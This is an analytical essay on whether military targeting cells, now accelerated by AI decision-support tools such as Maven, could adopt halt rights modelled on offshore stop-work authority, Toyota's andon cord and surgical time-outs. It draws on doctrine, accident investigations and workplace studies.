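# Stop-work authority, andon cords and surgical time-outs as models for halting military strikes

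## How a strike is approved and what a right to halt it would be

A halt right is any team member's standing power to stop an operation at once, without first persuading a superior. Some civilian trades have this right or something close to it. In oil and gas and other hazardous industries, stop-work authority lets any worker stop a job that looks unsafe. On an offshore facility, one named person, the ultimate work authority, may let the work resume. In car assembly, a worker uses an andon cord, which may be a cord or a button, to signal a problem, and the line stops if nobody solves it in time. In surgery, a time-out is a scheduled pause before the first incision in which the team confirms the patient, site and procedure aloud.

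Whether an armed force could give a similar power to the people who prepare its air strikes depends on how they work, what each of them can see, and how much time they have. Software that proposes targets has recently changed all three.

### From nomination to release

A targeting cell is the group of analysts, planners, lawyers and officers who prepare targets for a commander's decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the American manual for this work. An ordinary planned target might be a warehouse at the edge of a port that an analyst believes holds missile parts.

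The analyst's proposal to strike the warehouse is called a nomination, which software can also produce. Intelligence staff open an electronic folder on the warehouse and add imagery, coordinates, a description of what the building does for the enemy, and any legal restrictions.

The next step, vetting, is optional. Intelligence agencies check that the building has the function described in the folder. The commander asks for vetting when there is a high risk of misidentifying a target or when civilians may also be using it. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the agencies. An unfavorable answer is not binding, because vetting responses "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target".

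A board then validates the warehouse by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how forces may fight). The military lawyer gives an advisory opinion at this stage. Staff also check the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals, schools and embassies that the law or the rules of engagement protect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, required them to verify every target against the latest list before attack. The check depends on an accurate database, so it will miss a clinic that moved into the warehouse last spring if nobody recorded the move.

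Planners choose a weapon and an aimpoint, and a certified analyst estimates the harm to people and buildings nearby. The method in the 2015 instruction had five levels, running from an initial look to a casualty estimate. In that edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to reflect that confirming the target's identity was not primarily this analyst's job. So an estimate can be accurate about the houses next door without establishing whether the warehouse holds missile parts. The instruction also barred staff from treating the estimate as the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target".

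Until 2018 American doctrine also set a number at this stage, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimated civilian casualties exceeded it, the strike went up for higher review. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, argued that without such a number nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous even without one.

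Staff normally put the warehouse on a single prioritised list with the other nominated targets. The approver, meaning the commander or a delegate with authority to order a strike, accepts, rejects or amends that list. The approved targets go into an air tasking order, which assigns missions to units for a 24-hour period, and authority to engage passes to the crews. During execution, staff confirm that the target still matters and that they have its location right, and they can change or cancel the strike. Identification checks continue through the engagement. Then a pilot or drone operator releases the weapon.

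Roughly, the work divides like this:

| Person | Has in view | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Imagery, intercepts and reports on the target itself | Builds the folder |
| Collateral damage analyst | Aimpoint, weapon, buildings and people nearby | Estimates harm |
| Lawyer | The folder, the estimate, the rules of engagement | Advises |
| Operations officer | Live picture of aircraft, friendly forces and new targets | Assigns, diverts or cancels missions |
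| Approver | Briefings and summaries, the priorities of the campaign | Approves, rejects or amends |
| Aircrew or drone operator | Coordinates, special instructions, own sensors | Releases the weapon |

The person who approves a strike has the most authority and probably sees the least raw evidence. If the target folder is wrong, the first person to notice will often be someone much more junior who is looking at one image.

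### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan strikes in advance. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, this planning runs 72 to 96 hours ahead of the strikes. Staff usually have about five daily orders in progress at once, with one being assessed, one being carried out and the rest being prepared.

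Three or four days give an uneasy analyst time to ask for another satellite pass or check with another agency. The weakness of deliberate targeting is that its information can be out of date. A target folder may be far older than the strike order based on it, and a building can change hands after the board has validated it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff partly allow for this. They want intelligence agencies to have a second chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

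Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations or that staff identified too late to include in the plan. Staff find a possible target, determine its identity and position, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, engage it, and assess the result. The U.S. Air Force accepts that staff may have to finish all of this in minutes, and suggests doing the steps at the same time. If one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, its crew may do most of the steps, with a much shorter approval process.

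The legal tests are the same in both cases, but there is less detail. The Air Force acknowledges that having less time for coordination increases risk, and that a diverted aircraft may be carrying the wrong munition, which can endanger civilians or friendly troops.

The distinction is about time, not whether the target is fixed or moving. Some strikes fit partly in both categories because staff plan them days ahead but launch them only when the expected person or vehicle appears.

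This difference matters a great deal when designing a halt right. Halting the warehouse strike two days beforehand takes some phone calls and perhaps means rescheduling it in a later order. Halting a strike on a missile launcher that is four minutes from a tunnel may mean losing the launcher and having to deal with whatever it does next. Under Air Force doctrine, commanders weigh that loss against the risks of haste.

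### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is the best-known American AI decision-support system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) uses that term for software that takes in many kinds of data, turns it into information suited to each user, and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. Maven came out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Google worked on the project early but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Defense One (2026) lists generating targets and matching munitions to them among Maven's core functions.

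*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, pieces together what a user of the system sees. Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around a possible target. When the user selects the box, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same interface. Large language models let the user question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

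*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and systems that advise from those that recommend or execute. Maven has features of nearly all of these. Rozouvan's *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes (May 2026) relays an example from a Palantir representative, in which Palantir's platform sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. The people who once carried a target from one screen to the next slowed the process, but any of them might have noticed that the target was wrong.

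The most quoted staffing figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS ties the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. The figure measures output and leaves the error rate unknown. Maven had 20,000 users by May 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) held licences. CSIS infers a current total of roughly 80,000 users, but that relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

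The first numbers from a large campaign come from the war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Breaking Defense quoted Stanley as saying that American forces had used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn declaration in which he credited AI with helping to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign's pace had settled. By comparison, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, puts the 52-day American campaign against the Houthis in Yemen in 2025 at a little under 20 a day.

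It is hard to say how much of this is due to Maven. CSIS describes the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, those targets came from Central Command's long-standing list, so they were planned targets, and many had been known well before that morning. The pace then eased, probably to save scarce long-range missiles, and rose again as Iranian air defences failed. Weapons stocks and control of the air set the pace along with software. However, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, in a campaign whose first day included the strike on a school in Minab.

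Deliberate targeting may also get faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a chance to shorten the 72-hour lead time of the air tasking cycle, which would make air power more responsive. A shorter lead time would also give analysts less time to reconsider a strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and says AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the AI systems. His promise may well be true, but it covers only who decides. Humans could make the final decision on each of 340 targets in a day without anyone having time to question one that was wrong.

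### What a halt right is

Suppose the analyst who built the warehouse folder looks at this morning's imagery and sees food trucks queuing outside when the aircraft is twenty minutes away. If she has a halt right, she can stop the strike without proving that the building is now a food depot or finding a colonel who agrees with her. The aircraft holds off until someone with restart authority, the power to let a halted strike go ahead, has looked into it. That person may conclude that she was mistaken and release the strike. Going ahead with the strike while her doubt is unresolved would be an override.

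Today, a targeting cell can mostly only advise. The commander receives the lawyer's opinion, the vetting response and the collateral damage estimate, but may proceed regardless. The mission continues while an analyst's doubt goes up the chain of command, and if nobody answers her in time, the weapon is released. A right to halt would reverse that default, so the strike would not happen while her doubt remained unanswered. Most of the right's value comes from this reversal, which also gives commanders reason to be wary of it.

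A commander's rank gives them the power to veto a strike, and the veto settles the matter. The analyst's halt only pauses the strike on the warehouse while somebody else decides whether it should go ahead. It doesn't change who has the authority to strike.

Someone who thinks a strike is unlawful could also refuse to do their own part, for example by declining to pass on the coordinates. A colleague could then pass them on, and the strike would go ahead on schedule.

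A scheduled pause works differently. If the cell stopped before every release to read the target's identity aloud, nobody would have to request the pause or find the nerve to interrupt. But the pause would come at a fixed moment, and the trucks might turn up ten minutes later. The surgical time-out is a scheduled pause, so it is the only one of the civilian models that is not itself a right to halt. A cell could easily have both a scheduled pause and a right to halt.

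### The last points for a halt

While the warehouse is still only a nominated target, stopping the strike takes only paperwork, because the analyst can withdraw the nomination or the board can reject it. After approval, someone has to amend the order and tell the unit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make a whole target list ineffective. Once the aircraft is in the air, controllers can still cancel the mission, divert the aircraft or give it another target, and the crew can hold fire if what they see does not match what they expected. Separately, the law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack in some circumstances.

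Whether a strike can be halted after release depends on the weapon. Recent versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile carry a satellite link through which controllers can send a new target in flight. With a laser-guided bomb or missile, the operator can steer the weapon away by moving the laser spot onto empty ground, if there is enough time and such ground is within reach. A standard Joint Direct Attack Munition, an ordinary bomb with a satellite-guidance kit, has no such link, so nobody can divert it after release. CSIS found that American aircraft over Iran could turn to these cheaper bombs as the air defences weakened. For a growing share of the strikes, the last chance to halt was therefore probably just before the pilot released the bomb.

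## Stop-work authority in oil and gas

Oil and gas companies working in American federal waters must, by law, give everyone on board the right to stop work. This requirement followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig's crew was finishing work on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas entered the well without anyone noticing. The *Safety Alert for the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) records a blowout, two explosions, eleven deaths, and a fire that burned until the rig sank two days later. In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator, required every operator to adopt a stop-work procedure. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, already had stop-work programmes at the time of the blowout.

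### What the rule requires

The current text is in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BSEE amended neighbouring sections in June 2026 but left sections 250.1930 and 250.1931, on stopping and restarting work, as it wrote them in 2013.

A deckhand who sees a crane swinging a load of pipe on a frayed sling over a work party may stop the lift himself. This authority belongs to "all personnel", meaning the operator's employees and contracted workers, so even a subcontractor's welder on his first day has it. Operators must give everyone the responsibility to stop work as well as the authority, so the deckhand also has a duty to act. He may instead decline to do his own part of the job, but that would not oblige the crane driver to stop, as a stop-work call would.

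The threshold is "imminent risk or danger", defined as any condition, activity or practice that one could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Despite the ordinary meaning of "imminent", the definition doesn't require the harm to be about to happen, so the frayed sling probably qualifies even if it might hold for another twenty lifts.

Several commenters on the draft rule objected that most offshore work is dangerous to some degree, and asked BSEE to limit stop-work authority to danger that was also "significant". In its replies in the Federal Register (2013), BSEE refused because significance is hard to quantify. It added that operators have some flexibility over which activities and risks their programmes address, which leaves it unclear how far a reluctant operator could narrow the authority.

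Once the deckhand calls the stop, everyone who receives it must comply immediately, even if the crane driver thinks the sling is fine. BSEE's commentary encourages whoever stopped the work to discuss the problem with colleagues and supervisors. The rule doesn't make this a condition of stopping, so they can talk after the work has stopped.

The person in charge of the lift has to make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, which rules out freezing the crane while the pipe hangs over the work party. The deckhand who calls the stop therefore doesn't need to know how to make the lift safe.

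Work resumes when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". This wording covers both an unsafe sling that has been replaced and a sound sling that a deckhand mistakenly thought was unsafe. The rule attaches no penalty to a mistaken stop.

Someone must then put the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable, which can be after the lift restarts. The section doesn't separately require a record of the stop or of who called it. That probably makes it easier to speak up, but it also makes stops harder to count.

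New workers learn the procedure at orientation, and every safety meeting must include a review of it. Every job safety analysis, the form on which a crew lists a task's hazards before starting, must contain it as a standard statement. Operators must keep records of this training and review for two years.

Workers must also be able to use this right "without fear of reprisal". Commenters told BSEE that before past offshore accidents, workers had hesitated to use stop-work programmes because they feared reprisal, and argued that the programmes should stay voluntary. BSEE replied that only a mandatory programme would make everyone aware of their responsibility. If an operator's safety programme falls short, BSEE can fine the operator or start proceedings to disqualify it. But neither section sets out what a worker should do if a manager punishes him for stopping work, and the wording may not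 reassure a worker who expects to lose his next contract.

### Why only one person can restart the work

Everyone on the facility must know at all times who holds ultimate work authority, including when it passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is working alongside a fixed platform, the operator must name one person with authority over both. A commenter asked BSEE to let the person with ultimate work authority be off site when a crew visits an unmanned platform, but BSEE insisted on having someone with that authority on site.

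Another commenter thought the supervisor of the stopped task would often be a better choice to restart it. BSEE disagreed because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety and operations of the whole facility. That reason is rather weak, and there are better ones. A junior colleague has just contradicted the task supervisor in front of his crew, and he is now behind schedule. If he could restart the work, he could end the stop as soon as he disagreed with it. He may also not know what other crews are doing nearby.

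Another reason to give more people the power to stop work is that somebody is then much more likely to catch a danger. If *n* people each independently have a chance *p* of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten people and a one-in-five chance each, that is about 89%.

The same formula is also an argument against sharing the power to restart widely. If any of the ten could restart the job, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance of a wrong restart would be about 40%. Giving more people the power to stop makes it more likely that someone will catch an error, but it also leads to more unnecessary stops. That is acceptable if a stop takes an hour and an accident kills people.

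These numbers are only illustrations, and the assumption of independence is generous because people who work together hear the same briefing and watch one another's faces. The person with ultimate work authority is on the operator's facility and has to keep the operator's schedule, so a single restart authority is not necessarily neutral.

### Deepwater Horizon

BOEMRE, the offshore regulator at the time, published its official findings in *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). According to *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011), a summary in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, investigators listed the rig crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings among the contributing causes. They also faulted BP for making critical decisions in the last days before the blowout without a formal risk assessment. The document that joined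 BP's and Transocean's safety programmes did not address well control.

On this account, the crew had reasons to stop but did not. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, was more critical of stop-work authority itself. CSB (2016) confirmed that both companies allowed any employee to call a stop. Most frontline workers on the rig said they were comfortable identifying the hazards around them. Their supervisors and the rig's leaders were less sure, and noted that the crew did not always identify major hazards, or the right controls for them, when planning a task.

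Most of the companies' efforts to involve workers had focused on occupational safety, which deals with injuries such as falls, rather than process safety, which means keeping dangerous fluids and pressures under control. A worker can be excellent at spotting a missing harness and still not know that a pressure reading means gas is coming up the well.

The two inquiries are compatible if the crew saw the warnings without grasping what they meant, but they suggest different remedies. Better protection from reprisal might have helped if the crew understood the danger and stayed quiet. If nobody understood it, nobody would have had a reason to use the right to stop work, however well it was written.

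CSB accepted that the 2013 rules were a marked improvement, but called stop-work authority a "weak substitute" for involving workers in preventing major accidents. It pointed out that a supervisor does the job safety analysis and the workers sign it, without necessarily helping to find the hazards. It preferred the elected safety representatives found on British, Norwegian and Australian installations. British representatives can investigate hazards, inspect equipment, and report an unsafe activity to the regulator if managers do not act on it. A representative who has spent months working on a well's hazards is more likely to know when to stop work. CSB also thought electing representatives would help workers overcome their fear of retaliation.

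### The Chevron refinery at Richmond

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a fairly small leak of gas oil, a flammable product of crude oil, from a pipe in the crude unit. The unit kept running while a team stripped insulation from the pipe, which then ruptured. CSB reported that the vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped, and that about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Its investigators concluded in a draft, covered by the trade magazine ISHN, that Chevron should have shut the unit down as soon as workers detected the leak.

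Chevron had a company-wide policy under which anyone could stop work over an unsafe condition. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that nobody used it to shut the unit down. Some of the people removing the insulation were uncomfortable with the job. Some recommended a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers present and did not formally invoke the policy. One employee told investigators that he had given his opinion and then walked away, because the decision belonged to the head operator.

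Another employee had asked whether they should stop and rethink the job, since he suspected the leak was higher up the pipe than everyone assumed. A manager answered that the job was an emergency and had to be done at once. Everybody else seemed to agree, and the employee let it go. He explained, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

Both men warned somebody senior of the danger, although the policy gave them the power to stop the work themselves. The second man's account also shows that the independence assumption is weak. He was probably not the only one with doubts, but each person who kept quiet made the others look more certain.

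The policy had worked at Richmond in smaller matters. Workers had stopped jobs over a skipped step in a procedure, bad weather, the wrong protective equipment, or poor precautions at height, but they held back when stopping meant shutting down a process unit. East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* adds that surveys cited by CSB had shown workers were reluctant to use their stop-work authority. A record of frequent small stops would therefore have been little help in predicting whether anyone would shut down a whole unit.

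CSB had seen a similar case in 1999, when a fire at the Tosco Avon refinery, also in California, killed four people. Tosco's managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. CSB replied that good planning is better than stop-work authority, because people have to use the authority in the middle of a job, when the pressure to finish is greatest. A worker may have to go against a supervisor's direct instructions while expensive contractors stand idle.

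In a 2010 RAD Group survey cited in the Richmond report, 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, reported stepping in on only 39% of the unsafe acts they observed. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the act effectively. Stepping in is a broader category than formally stopping a job, so the rate for formal stops may well be lower.

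CSB wanted companies to set shutdown criteria before an emergency. The people at a leaking pipe would check the leak against those criteria and shut the unit down if it met them, without having to weigh the risk on the spot or win an argument about it. Chevron has since written a leak response protocol. CSB ranks stop-work authority below such procedures, as a way to catch some of the remaining risk.

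CSB also recommended a different restart arrangement to California, under which work that refinery workers perceived as unsafe would stay stopped "until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes". Workers could then turn to the regulator if the employer refused to act. The offshore rule leaves the restart decision to one person on the facility, which is faster but puts a lot of trust in that person.

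### Crews that stop work every day

Stopping work can look like an act of courage in the accidents, but it was routine for the crews in Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*. Havinga spent three months inside a water utility to see how its safety system affected frontline work. He rode along with six maintenance crews, ten operators in total, who repaired burst mains, leaking pipes and faulty valves. Some worked alone from a truck, and others worked in pairs with an excavator. Stopping became a subject of the study only after he overheard two new operators discussing when to hand over a job and realised that he had been watching crews stop work all along.

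The researchers defined a stop broadly, as any case in which a crew considered not finishing, or decided not to finish, a job at the assigned time with its usual members. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Pairs handed over work less often, but still more than once a week on average. More than half of the observed days included a stop.

Usually the crew returned the job to the dispatch desk with a note listing what the next crew would need. The job might need a bigger team or a tool that was not on the truck, or it might run past the end of the shift. Sometimes the repair would have cut off a street's water at dinner time. Dispatchers often expected jobs to come back, because members of the public had reported the faults and did not always know what they were looking at.

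Crews did not have to justify a decision to stop work or convince anyone that it was right, and knowing when to hand over a job was part of being good at it. Operators said that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue, and that people had listened and nobody had punished them.

Checklists had very little effect. The utility had them for common hazardous tasks, and a crew that could not meet a requirement was supposed to cancel the job or get special permission. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on the checklist they had filled in that day was impossible to meet. Some ticked the item anyway, some left it blank, and some put a cross, but they then did the work in much the same way.

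Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. The site was inside a rail corridor, where the utility required a railway observer. The operator knew this from memory and never opened the checklist. Stopping made sense to him because the next crew could bring an observer. If he had stopped over a requirement that no crew could meet, the next crew would have faced the same problem.

Crews therefore compared doing the job now with doing it later, and stopped when later looked better. For the same reason, they were reluctant to leave when customers had no water, when no replacement crew was free, or when they had already dug a hole that would endanger passers-by. At the most remote depot, where operators tended to hear what happened to jobs they had handed back, they talked more about the strain that stopping put on colleagues.

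Havinga and colleagues concluded that stopping is easier when workers can think of it as handing the work over. They advised organisations to give crews a ready alternative, such as a specialised team that can take the job, and to teach handovers as part of ordinary training. The finding is useful, but it comes from one utility and a very wide definition of stopping work, and many of the stops had little to do with danger. Interviewed for *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, Havinga said there are probably many difficult stop-work decisions as well. The Richmond crew had nobody to hand a leaking pipe to, and its alternative was to shut down the unit.

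Workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry described conditions closer to those at Richmond. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with people in various roles and found that stopping depends on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as the individual's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary, workers worried about how others would react, whether they had the standing to object, and whether their jobs were secure. Having to justify a stop also held people back. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did a written policy that workers could cite as the reason.

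Greenshields (2017) takes a less favourable view of written policies in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, a master's thesis based on six interviews in Western Canada with people experienced in several safety-critical industries. He found that formal schemes became counterproductive because a stop brought bureaucracy and a possible reprimand, and that workers prevented more harm by quietly telling a colleague that he was standing in a dangerous place. Even that carried some risk, since the company's reporting system might record the warning as a near miss.

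Six interviews can't settle whether formal schemes work, and focus groups record what people say about stopping rather than what they do. The water utility study has the advantage of direct observation, but it isn't fully independent of the focus groups because Andrew Rae worked on both. Still, all three studies link reluctance to stop with having to explain oneself. The utility's crews stopped freely when nobody asked them to justify it, while the gas workers and Greenshields's interviewees hesitated when a stop meant an argument or a form. A written policy may help workers who have to confront somebody but do very little for those who can pass the job along.

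### Whether it prevents accidents

None of these three studies measured accidents, so they cannot show that stop-work authority prevents them. Havinga and colleagues describe the results of stop-work interventions as "limited success". They also point to crew resource management, a type of aviation training that at first heavily emphasized teaching junior crew to challenge their captains. Some courses made people more willing to speak up in training exercises, but reviews did not find that the training as a whole improved safety, in aviation or outside it.

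Accident inquiries aren't a substitute for that measurement, because they examine only cases where work wasn't stopped, not accidents that a stop prevented. Comparing facilities with and without stop-work authority would also be difficult, because major blowouts are rare, every operator in federal waters has been under the same rule since 2014, and companies such as BP had stop-work policies long before it. A count of stops would be ambiguous too, since a low number could mean that the work is safe or that workers are afraid to stop it.

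Written stop-work policies can also give managers a way to blame a worker who failed to stop. The right to stop is much older than the offshore rule. In the 1980s, researchers described how the lowest-ranking sailors on an aircraft carrier could suspend flight operations.

One commenter on the 2013 rule proposed that operators commission an independent, anonymous survey of their workers at least every three years, to check whether practices such as stopping work had become part of the culture. BSEE saw value in the idea and said it would consider it for future rules. The current regulations for offshore safety programmes, including the June 2026 amendments, do not require such a survey.

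## The andon cord at Toyota and its copies

Workers at the Richmond refinery could voice a doubt or shut down a whole process unit, but they had no formal step in between. Toyota's assembly workers can pull the andon cord, which first brings a team leader to help.

In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, fitted a power loom with a device that stopped it when a thread broke. Toyota still treats stopping at the first abnormality as one of the two pillars of its production system. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that an andon was originally a paper lantern. In a factory it is the lit signboard that shows which workstation has a problem.

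### From the pull to the stop

If a worker installing a seat can't tighten a bolt, she pulls a rope above her head or presses a button. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's description of what happens next. A lamp with her station's number lights up on the signboard, and the car keeps moving while a supervisor hurries over to help. The conveyor halts only once it has carried the car on to a "fixed position", where each worker has finished the job in hand. At Toyota's Kentucky plant, a tune also plays so the team leader knows to check the board.

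The team leader has until the end of the worker's job cycle, about a minute, to free the bolt. If he does, the line never stops. Otherwise it stops with the car at the end of the station, and the problem can then go all the way up to the plant manager, according to *Pulling the Andon Cord* (Ballé, 2010).

The delay gives the leader time to act and protects everyone else's work. If the conveyor stopped the moment somebody pulled the cord, dozens of other workers would have to stop with a part half fitted. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches Toyota's methods, warns that this could lead to incorrect assembly. When the conveyor stops at the fixed position, they have all just finished a job. The offshore requirement for an orderly stop serves a similar purpose.

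Accounts differ on who stops the line. Toyota's Kentucky plant says the line stops if the team leader can't solve the problem in time. John Shook, whom Toyota hired in 1983 to help set up a joint plant with General Motors (GM), writes in *How to Change a Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the line stops only once the team leader decides to let it. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes a worker who pulls once for help and, if necessary, again to stop the line. When a reader asked Toyota UK whether a pull stops the line or only raises an alert, the company replied that both descriptions were essentially correct.

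Under the Kentucky version, the line stops if the leader doesn't come in time, so the stop doesn't depend on anyone responding. Under Shook's version, the worker can always call for help, but the leader decides whether to stop the line. Both versions give the leader a chance to keep the line running before it stops, which makes the cord weaker than offshore stop-work authority, under which the job stops first.

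Toyota has begun replacing the cords with wireless buttons because they reduce clutter and are easier to reposition, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory “Andon Cord” for Wireless Buttons*. Pressing a button still lights the board and calls the leader.

### How often the line stops

Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* takes its figures from the Kentucky plant's own virtual tour. Workers there pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles, and a new car reached each station every 55 seconds. The plant described the cord as "more of an alert system" than a line stop.

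The best available figure for how often the line stops comes from Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology teaching case that uses Toyota data from the 1990s. It assumes that workers complete about 550 jobs for every signal that stops the line. If a job means one worker's turn at one car, 550 jobs at Kentucky's pace take a little over eight hours, so each workstation would stop the line about once a shift.

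Together, the two sources suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of pulls would stop the line. Flinchbaugh puts a typical assembly plant at 250 to 500 workstations. If 2,000 cars a day each pass through that many stations, the workers do between 500,000 and 1 million jobs a day, which implies 900 to 1,800 stops against 5,000 pulls. A single worker would pull the cord three to five times a shift, and the leader would usually fix the problem before the car reached the end of the station.

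This estimate mixes figures from different years and conflicts with another count. The BBC reported in the late 2000s that workers at the same Kentucky plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the plant's own figure, and less than the number of stops estimated above. The BBC may have counted something narrower, such as pulls on one section of the line.

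Toyota also designs its factories so that a stop does little damage. Flinchbaugh describes a line divided into segments of 20 to 40 workstations, with a buffer of finished work between segments. In his example the buffer holds 15 cars and the next segment takes one every 103 seconds, so when the buffer is full, a team can stop for about 25 minutes before anyone downstream runs out of work. The upstream segment runs 3% faster so that it can catch up. Even so, the design allows for the final segment to have nothing to work on 8% of the time.

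Without buffers, one worker's pull of the cord could stop the whole plant. Helper and Henderson cite an estimate that each minute of downtime on a line building a popular model costs $10,000 in lost profit.

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who built much of Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. A low count of offshore stops could likewise be a good sign or a bad one.

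### NUMMI

In 1984 Toyota and GM began building cars together in Fremont, California, at a plant that GM had closed two years earlier. They called the venture New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. GM wanted to learn how to make a small car profitably, and Toyota wanted to learn how to manufacture in the United States.

Fremont had been one of GM's worst plants. More than 20% of the workforce was often absent without an excuse, and the union had a backlog of over 1,000 grievances. GM's plants had a cardinal rule that the line must never stop, on the theory that workers would otherwise stop it all the time to avoid work. When Toyota proposed the cord, some GM managers asked whether it really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota answered that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem.

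Nearly all of NUMMI's assembly workers had worked at the old plant, and Toyota agreed to rehire the whole union leadership. Everyone with a supervisory role, including the hourly team leaders, spent at least two weeks at a Toyota plant in Japan, working alongside people who did the same job. When Shook asked them at the end what they most wanted to take home, they always named the habit of solving problems without looking for someone to blame.

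Some of the managers found this harder. Six young GM managers worked under Susumu Uchikawa, who ran production control, and they answered "No problem!" whenever he asked how things were going. He eventually lost his temper and told them that having no problem was a problem, because a manager's job was to see problems.

According to Shook, absenteeism fell immediately to about 2%, and within a year the plant's quality went from the worst in GM to the best. Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI's productivity and quality became comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan. Shook considers the cord the best example of how the culture changed. But the cord came with new management, new training and a new relationship with the union, so nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

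The labour magazine Labor Notes argues in *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* that Toyota's system cut jobs into more repetitive pieces, put workers under more stress and discarded them when their bodies gave out. The Kentucky plant told workers to pull the cord whenever they couldn't keep up with the pace, so some of its 5,000 daily pulls may have resulted from the strain that Labor Notes describes.

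### The copies at General Motors and Ford

GM part-owned NUMMI, a working example of Toyota's practices, but needed more than two decades to imitate them consistently. Helper and Henderson repeat a story from Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised the company. In it, a vice president ordered a GM manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this was crazy, because he couldn't photograph employees' motivation or good relations with the union.

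GM introduced parts of the system at its plant in Van Nuys, also in California. The improvement was much smaller, and GM soon closed the plant. Lean Blog (2015) quotes a radio interview with Larry Spiegel, who had moved there from NUMMI to help with the launch. Van Nuys workers got no trips to Japan and were sceptical from the start. Spiegel said too many people were convinced they didn't need to change.

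Helper and Henderson explain the difficulty in terms of relational contracts, which are understandings that neither side can fully write down in advance or prove afterwards. Both sides keep them because they expect to go on dealing with each other. Nobody can list every situation in which a worker should pull the cord, so managers have to trust workers' judgement, and workers have to trust that managers won't punish them for using it.

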